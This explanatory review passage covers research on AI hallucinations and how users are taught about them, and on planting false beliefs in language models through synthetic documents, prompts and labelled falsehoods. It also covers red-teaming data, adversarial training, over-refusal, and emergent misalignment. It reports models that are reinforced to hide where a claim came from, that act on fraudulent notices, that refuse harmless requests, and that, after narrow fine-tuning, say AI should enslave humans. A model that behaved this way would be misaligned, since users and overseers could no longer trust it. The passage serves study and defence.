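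Explaining why AI systems make mistakes may not help much either. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT to promote trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Before reading it, some people read an explanation that AI systems reflect human biases and state falsehoods. In the second experiment, the explanation also described how these systems invent statistics, quotations and experts.

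The explanation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views about economics. A correction after the article reduced that influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The explanation's effect in that experiment was 0.25, which did not differ significantly from the correction's, so the explanation may have helped a little. People who got both showed about as little of the article's influence as people who had never read it. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers who distrusted AI still didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws. No group read the explanation before an accurate AI-written article, so the experiments did not test whether the explanation also made people reject good information.

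*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research of this kind and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed results. The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a user may doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Most researchers measure only reliance. The review's main table covers 18 studies and lists signal detection measures as the outcome for only one, by Pak and colleagues.

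Making answers easier to check seems more promising than reminding users that answers may be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, according to the review. An explanation can make a wrong answer look complete. People relied less on incorrect answers when these came with links to sources, which give readers somewhere to check them.

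### Showing errors and explaining where they occur

Users can also see a system's errors for themselves. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

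Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. By that standard, people bid too little after one error, and their bids then fell too little with further errors. They may have doubted themselves as well as the tool, since they had to write its instructions in the second part.

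Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are surprising. Bids in the two cases averaged 23 and 25 cents, which was not a significant difference. The main results concern average bids, so they don't show whether people learned to bid less for the kinds of diagram the tool failed on.

Eva needs that kind of learning. Suppose her assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of which contain errors, and 6 of those 10 are among the 15 answers that cite a court case. She can catch 6 errors by checking those 15 answers, compared with an average of 1.5 if she checks 15 at random.

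In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) propose two measures of whether such a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

For Eva's court cases, the coverage is 60% (6/10) and the error ratio is 0.67 (6/9). A pattern with low coverage misses most errors, and one with a low error ratio makes users doubt many right answers. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means that at least one in three answers that fit the pattern is wrong.

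Some evidence suggests that teaching people the patterns in an AI system's mistakes helps. The most promising result of this kind in the review by Blanchard and colleagues comes from a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. People noticed more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. But when Mozannar and colleagues taught people the failure patterns of GPT-3.5 in the same year, they did not answer exam questions more accurately with its help.

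Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a user may correctly decide not to trust the model on an algebra problem and then get the problem wrong on her own. Teaching the patterns improved people's predictions of whether the model would succeed or fail, but it did not raise the accuracy of people working with the model. The prediction test penalises general suspicion, because someone who predicted failure every time would score badly wherever the model usually succeeds. The lesson is still limited, since knowing when to doubt an answer does not give a user the right one.

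More general courses have left users vulnerable to AI errors. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI received suggestions from ChatGPT. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

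Training users can also change the answers an AI system gives them. A sycophantic model, one that tends to agree with its user, may repeat the user's mistakes. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write instructions for an AI assistant. Some of the training focused on this problem. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with the assistant. After the participants' training, the assistant copied their incorrect rankings less often and gave better advice, but errors in the conversation still affected its later answers.

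### Whether users absorb the false examples

A lesson on hallucinations has to include examples, and Ben could later remember an invented court case but forget that it was invented. None of the experiments above measured whether people later believed the false answers they had seen as examples, and there seems to be no direct test of this elsewhere.

Some of the experiments carried little risk of this, because a badly drawn diagram or a poor forecast contains no general claim for anyone to remember. The fabricated answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues are a better guide to the risk, because most people failed to recognise the minor ones as false even while judging their accuracy. Someone who sees such an answer in a lesson and doesn't learn the correct one could easily go on believing it. The economics article also influenced readers who had just learned that AI systems invent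 evidence.

Research on classroom tests suggests showing the correct answer straight after the false one, since this made students less likely to repeat wrong options. A simple, direct test would have one group study hallucinations with corrections, another study them without corrections, and a third study none. A few weeks later, all three groups would rate the truth of the hallucinated claims, mixed with true ones. Until someone runs this test, the safest examples are errors that users can check themselves, such as a miscounted letter or a misread chart, rather than plausible medical or legal claims.

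### How examples go out of date

Another drawback of errors that are easy to check is that developers often fix them. A lesson from 2024 might have shown a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word. If Eva tries this on a current model and gets the right answer, she may conclude that the whole lesson is out of date.

The differences between two older models show how quickly an error pattern can stop being useful to teach. Stringham and colleagues examined 4,900 school mathematics problems covering 49 skills. For GPT-3.5, five skills had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and together they accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one skill did, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. To update their lesson, teachers would first have to find the new patterns, and the automated methods the researchers tested for this gave mixed results.

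One right answer, like the one Eva got when she tried the letter-counting example, is weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five out of five right only 86% of the time. A lesson could therefore repeat the same question with slightly different wording, so that users see both right and wrong answers from the same model.

Models also still make mistakes with images. Tests with *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, revealed consistent weaknesses in tasks from reading text in images to tracking objects. Users can often catch these errors by looking at the picture, but they can't catch an invented fact about a drug that way.

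But a warning about images would cast doubt on many correct answers. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 1,000 answers, and 22 of those errors are among 400 answers about images. The warning's coverage is 22/30, or 73%, but its error ratio is only 22 errors to 378 correct answers, or 0.06. About 94% of the answers covered by the warning would be correct.

General suspicion also does more harm as models improve. When Eva's assistant was right 90% of the time, seeing its failures led her to reject nine right answers for every extra error she caught. If the assistant were right 98% of the time and she reacted in the same way, she would reject 49 right answers for every extra error.

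## Training models on statements marked as false

Developers can show false statements to models as well as to users. Web text already contains fact-checks and lists of common myths, and some researchers propose adding labelled falsehoods to training data so that models learn to reject them. But a model trained on "The following story is false: raw onion in your socks cures flu" might instead learn that raw onion cures flu.

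### How a label can fail

Training lowers the total penalty on a text's tokens. The penalty depends on the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, not on whether the text is true. In the onion sentence, "cures flu" comes after both "raw onion in your socks" and "The following story is false". The model could learn to expect the claim only after a warning, or to expect it with or without one. Both would reduce the penalty on this sentence equally.

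A toy model with two adjustable values, a and b, illustrates the problem. It gives "cures" a probability of σ(a + bL) after "raw onion in your socks", where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a probability, and L is 1 if the text has a label and 0 if it doesn't. The value a is the general link between onions and cures, and b is how much a label changes that link. If a starts at −4 and b at 0, the probability is initially 1.8% with or without a label.

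Training on labelled texts alone raises a and b by equal amounts, because the penalty is equally sensitive to both. When the claim's probability after a label reaches 90%, a and b have each risen by 3.1, and its probability without a label has risen from 1.8% to 29%. Adding unlabelled texts saying that onions do nothing for flu would lower a again, so b would account for more of the claim's probability after a label. A label therefore protects the model only if training ties the claim to the label.

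This explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that a language model, with its billions of weights, divides the learning in this way.

### Planting false facts with documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, from four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example |
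|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then planned types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generated ideas for each type, and wrote and revised the documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B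 on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

For comparison, they also put the claims in the model's prompt, using the most convincing of 20 machine-written versions, and tried editing particular weights directly. The edits rarely produced a coherent belief.

The first tests checked whether the model used the planted claim in related tasks. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompts led models to apply the planted claims in such tasks, though less often when the claims were egregious.

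The second group of tests challenged the belief. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text about it.

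Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens also had a negligible effect on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B's belief in six claims planted in it. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The researchers also trained probes on the model's internal activity. One, trained on general-knowledge statements, mostly classed the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the planted claim was egregious. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements, picked out most of the falsehoods. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where this probe succeeded, the model may have represented the claim as true, because the synthetic documents had quirks that a probe could detect, such as an unusual number of words expressing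 surprise.

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims took more text. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. Variety in the documents mattered more for indirect questions, such as one about the bakery's budget, than for direct ones.

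### Disclaimers and pretending

Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to the top of every document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. A third attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the other claims.

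The model could interpret the disclaimers, since it easily identified such documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. Either it didn't apply this ability during training, or doing so didn't affect what it learned. People can remember a claim after forgetting that it was labelled false, but this model may never have connected the label to the claim.

The toy model partly fits these results. If an egregious claim starts at a = −10, a probability of about 0.005%, training on labelled texts until its probability after a label reaches 90% raises its probability without a label to only 2%. A more plausible claim that starts at a = −2, or 12%, ends at 52% without a label. Training on unlabelled texts would have raised both claims to 90%, so the toy model correctly predicts that labels help more with egregious claims. But it also predicts that a label helps somewhat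 with the plausible claim, and the experiments found little sign of this.

Another detail of the method suggests that models can learn to respond to something at the top of a document. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues began each document with a meaningless marker and left the marker out of the penalty. Without the marker and the web pages, models tended to mention the planted claim in conversations about other subjects. With both, models did this much less but believed the claim about as firmly.

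An instruction to pretend worked much better than a disclaimer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on conversations between a user and an assistant, each beginning with an instruction that gave the false account, called it false and told the model to act as if it were true. They removed the instruction before testing. The results depended on both the instruction and the format:

| | Disclaimer | Instruction to pretend |
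|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less belief in egregious claims only | No belief in egregious claims, less in others on one of the harder tests |
| Conversations | Less belief in egregious claims only | No belief in any class of claim |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how it plays the role rather than how it normally answers. The toy model offers a compatible explanation, since each training step changes a and b in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives the correct next token. Once told to pretend, a model that can follow instructions will give the false statements a high probability, so training changes little. Inoculation prompting, which adds requests for bad behaviour to training examples, uses a similar idea.

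The pretend condition puts the false account in the prompt, where the model could copy it, but that can't be the only reason it works. The longer disclaimer also summarised the false account, and the model still believed plausible claims. What the model had to do with the account, and whether it was holding a conversation, also seem to have mattered.

### False claims in a prompt

A false claim in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so what the model already knows about the subject can still contradict it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to overcome this with a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special field of its prompt, so that researchers wouldn't have to fine-tune a new model for every claim.

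They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 claims, mostly false. They put each document's claim in the field before it and applied the penalty to the document but not the field. They then tested the model on claims that weren't used in training.

They looked for signs of disbelief using a "Jacobian lens", which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the unmodified model processed a false claim, the average count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 for a true claim. In the fine-tuned model, the averages were 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so the difference had nearly vanished.

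They also challenged the models in four conversations about each of 80 false claims. The user asked whether the claim was accurate, then twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted it. The unmodified model asserted the claim from start to finish in 0.6% of the 320 conversations, the fine-tuned model in 47%, and a version with extra reinforcement learning in 55%.

Sutradhar and Roger had taught the models to treat the field as a source of fact, and the reinforcement learning rewarded them for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. This differs from ordinary training on documents about a single claim, and the 55% may partly reflect a learned habit of hiding where the claim came from. The 0.6% is easier to interpret, and it agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that prompted beliefs collapse under pressure.

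A false claim given to a model in a prompt can still do harm before the model gives it up. Slocum and colleagues' prompted models used false claims when doing tasks, and a user who doesn't challenge an answer may never discover that the model would have given up the claim.

### Losing track of what is real

Fine-tuning on false documents can also affect what a model says about things the documents never mentioned. Sutradhar and Roger measured this with a test from Nutter and colleagues' *Grafting* (2026). They asked models to complete prompts such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". The Ondari is one of 24 invented items, each paired with a real one of the same kind, here the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average probability of "real" for real items minus the average for invented ones.

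| Model | Real items | Invented items | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Fine-tuned on documents about one claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Fine-tuned with many claims in the prompt field | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Ordinary document training made the models more willing to accept invented things, but no more doubtful about real ones. If we treat the averages as hit and false alarm rates, d′ fell from about 4.0 before this training to 2.2 after it, which means the models got worse at telling real things from invented ones. The criterion c fell from 0.4 to −0.7, which means they also became more credulous.

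Separation for famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, fell much less, from 0.992 to 0.925, probably because the models had already learned that it was fictional. A model has learned nothing about an invented mineral or treaty, so it has to rely on the name alone.

One likely cause is the supporting detail in synthetic documents, which are full of invented experts and institutes. A model trained on thousands of these documents has seen many unfamiliar names presented as real. For instance, Slocum and colleagues' description of a false theory about financial markets credits it to a fictional researcher and cites a fictional institute.

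Standard ability tests would not have revealed the damage. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear change on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and mathematics. A developer who fine-tunes a model on false material should therefore also test how it responds to invented names.

### Learning which sources to trust

A model might cope better with false statements if it learned which sources are unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers about famous people, replacing the names with meaningless aliases. Separate statements linked the aliases to the names, and each began with one of two random strings, each representing a different source.

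Statements with the first string were consistent with the answers, so if one linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Statements with the second string contradicted the answers, so if one linked an alias to Socrates, the answers might describe someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about these aliases better if the statements had begun with the reliable string. The two kinds of statement were equally easy to learn word for word, so the model had learned to make more use of the content of the reliable ones.

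The effect was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions, and it grew with model size. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a third string it had never seen than with the reliable string, which is hard to explain.

A side experiment that skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not" bears more directly on labels. Questions asking directly for the name showed that the model had learned more from "is" than from "is not", but questions about details such as the person's country did not. Either the denied links influenced the answers about details as much as the asserted ones did, or the model learned too little from both to show a difference.

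The researchers also used a probe to look for traces of the source in the model's internal activity while it answered questions. With the standard word order, the probe could not tell which string had introduced an alias. This suggests that the source affects what the model learns, and that the model does not look it up when answering. However, the probe succeeded when the alias came before the string.

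One proposed explanation is that when the model learns a statement from the reliable source, its weights may change in ways that also help it answer related questions, and that this happens less with statements from the unreliable source. The researchers measured a difference of this kind, but they don't consider the effect fully explained.

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their synthetic documents by revising them to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none. Belief in the planted claims hardly changed. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests.

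These results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' fine-tuning data included evidence that one source contradicted the answers. Slocum and colleagues' data included no such evidence against any source it mentioned, and its thousands of documents were consistent with one another. A source's track record may matter more than how authoritative it looks. If so, a model could learn to treat a conspiracy theory as reliable when many pages repeat it consistently, a risk that Krasheninnikov and colleagues also raise.

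### Labelled falsehoods as a vaccine

*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding small "doses" of false claims to fine-tuning, each with a label and a correction. In the toy model, a correction would help because there would be something to learn besides the claim. The format also matters, because training doesn't directly make the claim's own words more likely if the claim appears in the user's message and the penalty applies only to a reply that rejects it.

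They mixed 1,611 fact-checked claims about politics, health and science with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so that false claims made up 5% of the examples. They tested four models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. After training, the models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. General knowledge scores hardly changed.

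Larger doses brought diminishing returns. One model rejected 79.0% of false claims after a 5% dose, 83.5% after 10% and 85.0% after 20%, but the largest dose lowered its general knowledge score from 58.4% to 55.2%. Some of the skill carried over to other subjects. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84% of new health claims and about 65% of claims about politics and science.

The rejection test contained no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The higher TruthfulQA scores suggest a real improvement, but Raza and colleagues don't compare the vaccinated models with models trained on the ordinary questions alone, which might also have improved. They list refusing legitimate questions as an open risk. Their vaccine contains only false claims, so it is more like a lesson of only hoaxes than practice with feedback on a mixture of true and false headlines.

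In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models that can act through software tools, for instance by making a payment, on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The correct response was to refuse the false notices and carry out the requests in the genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, including fraudulent text messages, and 203 genuine requests.

In some tests, the model first rated how credible the notice was. The table shows results before and after training. For d′, hits are completed genuine requests and false alarms are successful attacks.

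| | Attacks acted on | Genuine requests completed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating first | 77.5%, then 27.3% | 97.5%, then 96.6% | 1.2, then 2.4 |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2%, then 70.9% | 97.5%, then 99.3% | 0.5, then 1.9 |
| Gemma, rating first | 86.8%, then 15.5% | 97.5%, then 83.9% | 0.8, then 2.0 |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6%, then 43.8% | 97.5%, then 99.0% | 0.4, then 2.5 |

Training improved discrimination in every row, although Gemma also refused more genuine requests when it rated notices first. Llama's improvement without a rating is less certain because it varied widely across three training runs. Models trained only on genuine notices acted on at least 97% of the attacks, so the protection depended on the false examples or the refusals paired with them.

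Warnings in the prompt were less selective. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, a short warning cut the rate of harmful actions on 196 false notices from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it completed also fell, from 89% to 48%. These figures imply that d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, so the warning made the model more cautious but no better at choosing when to act. Prebunks with examples of false notices or reports prevented no more harmful actions than the short warning in any of the five models tested.

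Without a warning, the models followed 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated as untrustworthy. Yet asking for the rating reduced harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points. This is somewhat similar to how judging whether a claim is true on first reading can make people less likely to believe it when it is repeated.

Kanaan and colleagues did not test whether their trained models came to believe the false notices. A model can learn to refuse a request to pay a fee and still say, when asked about the organisation, that the fee exists. Anyone who wants to use labelled falsehoods to protect models against false content would need to test both what the model refuses and what it believes.

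### From fine-tuning to full training

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models from a few families, chiefly Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Slocum and colleagues tested models from 1 billion to 72 billion weights and found that belief was as strong or stronger in the larger ones. Belief was also strong in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained on conversations. So there is little sign that larger models resist this kind of training, but the newest models in their study date from 2025.

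Labels could work better in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because the data there contains many texts that state the truth alongside those that make a false claim. In the toy model, the true texts would push *a* back down. But Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported one false claim, and a disclaimer at the top had to outweigh a page of persuasive detail. Most fact-checks argue against the claim throughout and explain what is true, as good corrections for people do. So if disclaimers fail on one-sided documents, that doesn't show that ordinary fact-checks in training data teach models the myths they refute.

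Pretraining could also make matters worse, because a popular myth may appear many thousands of times, often without any label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial statements about numbers, and these models also learned more from the reliable source. The effect was weak, and the researchers have yet to reproduce it with the kind of data used to train real language models.

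## What models learn from red-teaming data and other bad examples

Examples of bad behaviour in training data can change how a model behaves, just as false claims can change what it says about the world. The change sometimes appears in situations that look nothing like the examples. Developers collect such examples on purpose in red-teaming datasets, and the effect depends on which parts of each record the developers train a model to produce.

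*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced one of the best-known of these datasets. According to *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024), it contains 38,961 attempts by crowdworkers to get offensive output from an AI system. Each record includes the conversation, the type of model involved, and the lowest "harmlessness score" that a separate scoring model assigned at any point. People added tags summarising the attack to only 742 records, about 2%.

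### One record and four ways to train on it

In an invented, harmless record, a user asks, "In what year did Australia move its capital to Sydney?" One response accepts the false premise and answers "1988". Another explains that the capital is Canberra and has never been Sydney. A rater gives the first response 1 out of 5 and the second 5. In the table, x is the question, b is the first (bad) response and g is the second (good) one.

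| What developers train on | Penalty that training reduces | What becomes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | −ln p(x, b, g and the ratings) | The question, both responses and the ratings |
| The good response only | −ln p(g given x) | The correction, after this question |
| The preference for g over b | −ln σ(β[R(g) − R(b)]) | The correction, compared with the accepting response |
| The ratings, in a separate classifier | −ln q(rating given x and the response) | The right rating, while the chat model stays the same |

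Training on the whole record treats everything in it as text to predict, so "1988" becomes a more likely answer. A rating that comes after the response can't change this, because the model has to predict the response before it reaches the rating. If the rating comes first, the model can learn to give bad responses after a 1 and good ones after a 5, and the developer can later put a 5 in the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of method in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, labeling each training text as toxic or non-toxic at the top. When they prompted the model with the non-toxic label, its toxicity score fell from 41.4 to 19.0 out of 100 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

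If developers train only on the correction, the accepting response tends to become less likely as the correction becomes more likely, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. But the penalty doesn't specifically target the accepting response.

Preference training does single it out. The formula in the table is from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method. R is the logarithm of a response's current probability divided by its probability before training, σ is the same function as in the toy model of labels, and β is a positive constant. With β = 1, the penalty starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.22 if the correction's probability doubles and the accepting response's halves, but also if the correction's probability halves and the accepting response's drops to an eighth of its starting value. So the method only ensures that the correction becomes more likely relative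 to the accepting response. Both may become less likely while something else, such as a refusal to discuss Australia, becomes more likely.

A separate classifier learns to predict the rating, and q is the probability it gives to the correct rating. It needs bad responses as well as good ones, because a classifier trained only on good responses would do best by rating everything 5. The chat model's weights don't change, so it can't learn to imitate the bad responses in the record. The developer still has to choose how bad a response must look before the system blocks it, and a stricter threshold also blocks more good responses.

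### Correcting questions that need no correction

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, trained models on records much like this one. Twenty people wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, such as "How long has the Sun been transparent?" They explained each mistake and edited each question as little as possible to make its premise true. Models of the time often accepted the false premise even when they could state the relevant fact. GPT-3 compared the size of tigers' eggs with that of chickens' eggs, but when asked directly, it correctly answered that tigers don't lay eggs.

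The researchers trained MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion weights, on 256 pairs of questions. They then repeated the training with some ordinary science questions mixed in. The last row of the table follows from the accuracy figures they report.

| | Before training | 256 pairs | 256 pairs and ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises caught | 8.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% |
| Ordinary questions wrongly flagged | 0% | 23.9% | 1.8% |
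| Edited true-premise questions wrongly flagged | 1% | 23% | 16% |

After training on the pairs alone, the model treated almost a quarter of ordinary questions as tricks, though this varied a lot across three training runs. Mixing in ordinary questions nearly eliminated this error and raised d′ for false premises against ordinary questions from about 1.6 to 2.7. d′ stayed at about 1.6 against the edited questions, which look almost the same as the false ones. The model had learned to stop treating ordinary science questions as tricks, but was no better at checking a premise when the wording gave no clue.

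Its answers to ordinary questions also got worse. Their overlap with the reference answers fell from 55% to 24%, or to 30% when the training included ordinary questions. Training on all 1,187 pairs along with ordinary questions gave an overlap of 49%. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models handle simple false premises easily, so researchers need subtler ones to test them.

### Adversarial training

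A fixed dataset covers only the attacks that somebody has already tried. In adversarial training, developers keep searching for inputs on which the current model does badly and train on those. Researchers write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [max over a in A of L(θ, a(x), y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x is an ordinary input, y is the right answer, L is the penalty, and A is the set of changes an attacker may make. The attacker picks the change that maximizes the penalty, and training then adjusts the weights to minimize that worst-case penalty.

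The method comes from image recognition. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a program mislabel a picture. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues found a fast way to produce such changes and trained on the altered pictures. In 2017, Madry and colleagues framed the task as a min-max problem and trained against stronger attacks. On a standard set of small photographs, their program's accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to a little under half, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to 87%.

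An invented example shows how min-max training can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Suppose a program can recognise animals by fine texture or by shape. Texture gives the right answer for 98% of ordinary pictures, but an attacker can always disguise it. Shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, with or without an attack. Min-max training makes the program rely on shape. Its accuracy under attack rises from 0% to 90%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures falls from 98% to 90% because it no longer uses texture.

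The protection is also narrow because training covers only the changes in A. Models trained to withstand tiny pixel changes could still fail when someone rotated the picture.

For a language model, A would have to include every wording, role-play, false premise and long conversation that might lead it astray. Nobody can search all of these, so red-teamers and automated programs only approximate the worst case, and training doesn't directly teach the model to resist types of attack they missed. If every training prompt is an attack, the model can also do well by refusing everything, so the average has to include harmless requests.

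### Refusing harmless requests

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests, such as one for help killing a frozen computer program. Over-refusal is the counterpart of Carla's blanket doubt, and d′ and c can distinguish it from good judgement in the same way. Refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a safe one counts as a false alarm, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

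In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) in 13 models. They gave the models the same requests under different system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions. Every model had a lower c, meaning it was readier to refuse, when the prompt told it to refuse harmful requests than when the prompt stressed answering directly. The average c was 0.30 with the first kind of prompt and 0.55 with the second. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse, without reliably improving d′.

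The choice of model affected d′ far more than the type of prompt did. It explained 91% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for the type of prompt. This suggests that improving models' judgement takes better training rather than firmer instructions, although the models also differed in size and age. The estimates are rough for the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open ones. The method also counts offering a safe alternative to an unsafe request as a failure to refuse, so it scores some sensible answers as misses.

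### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it asserted that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave them at a rate of about 50%.

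Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. An assistant looks malicious when it slips a flaw into someone's program, but helpful if the user asked for the flaw.

Suppose a model starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing a malicious character. Such a character would write flawed code without warning the user 80% of the time, compared with 5% for an ordinary assistant, so each example of this multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 16. After three examples, the probability of the malicious character is about 80%. If the user asks for flawed code, both characters would write it equally often, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation,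 and the calculation doesn't explain why the model settles on a malicious character instead of a merely careless one.

Some evidence from inside models supports the idea that misaligned models take on a character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used a program that splits a model's internal activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. One "toxic persona" feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found stories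 about villains and domination.

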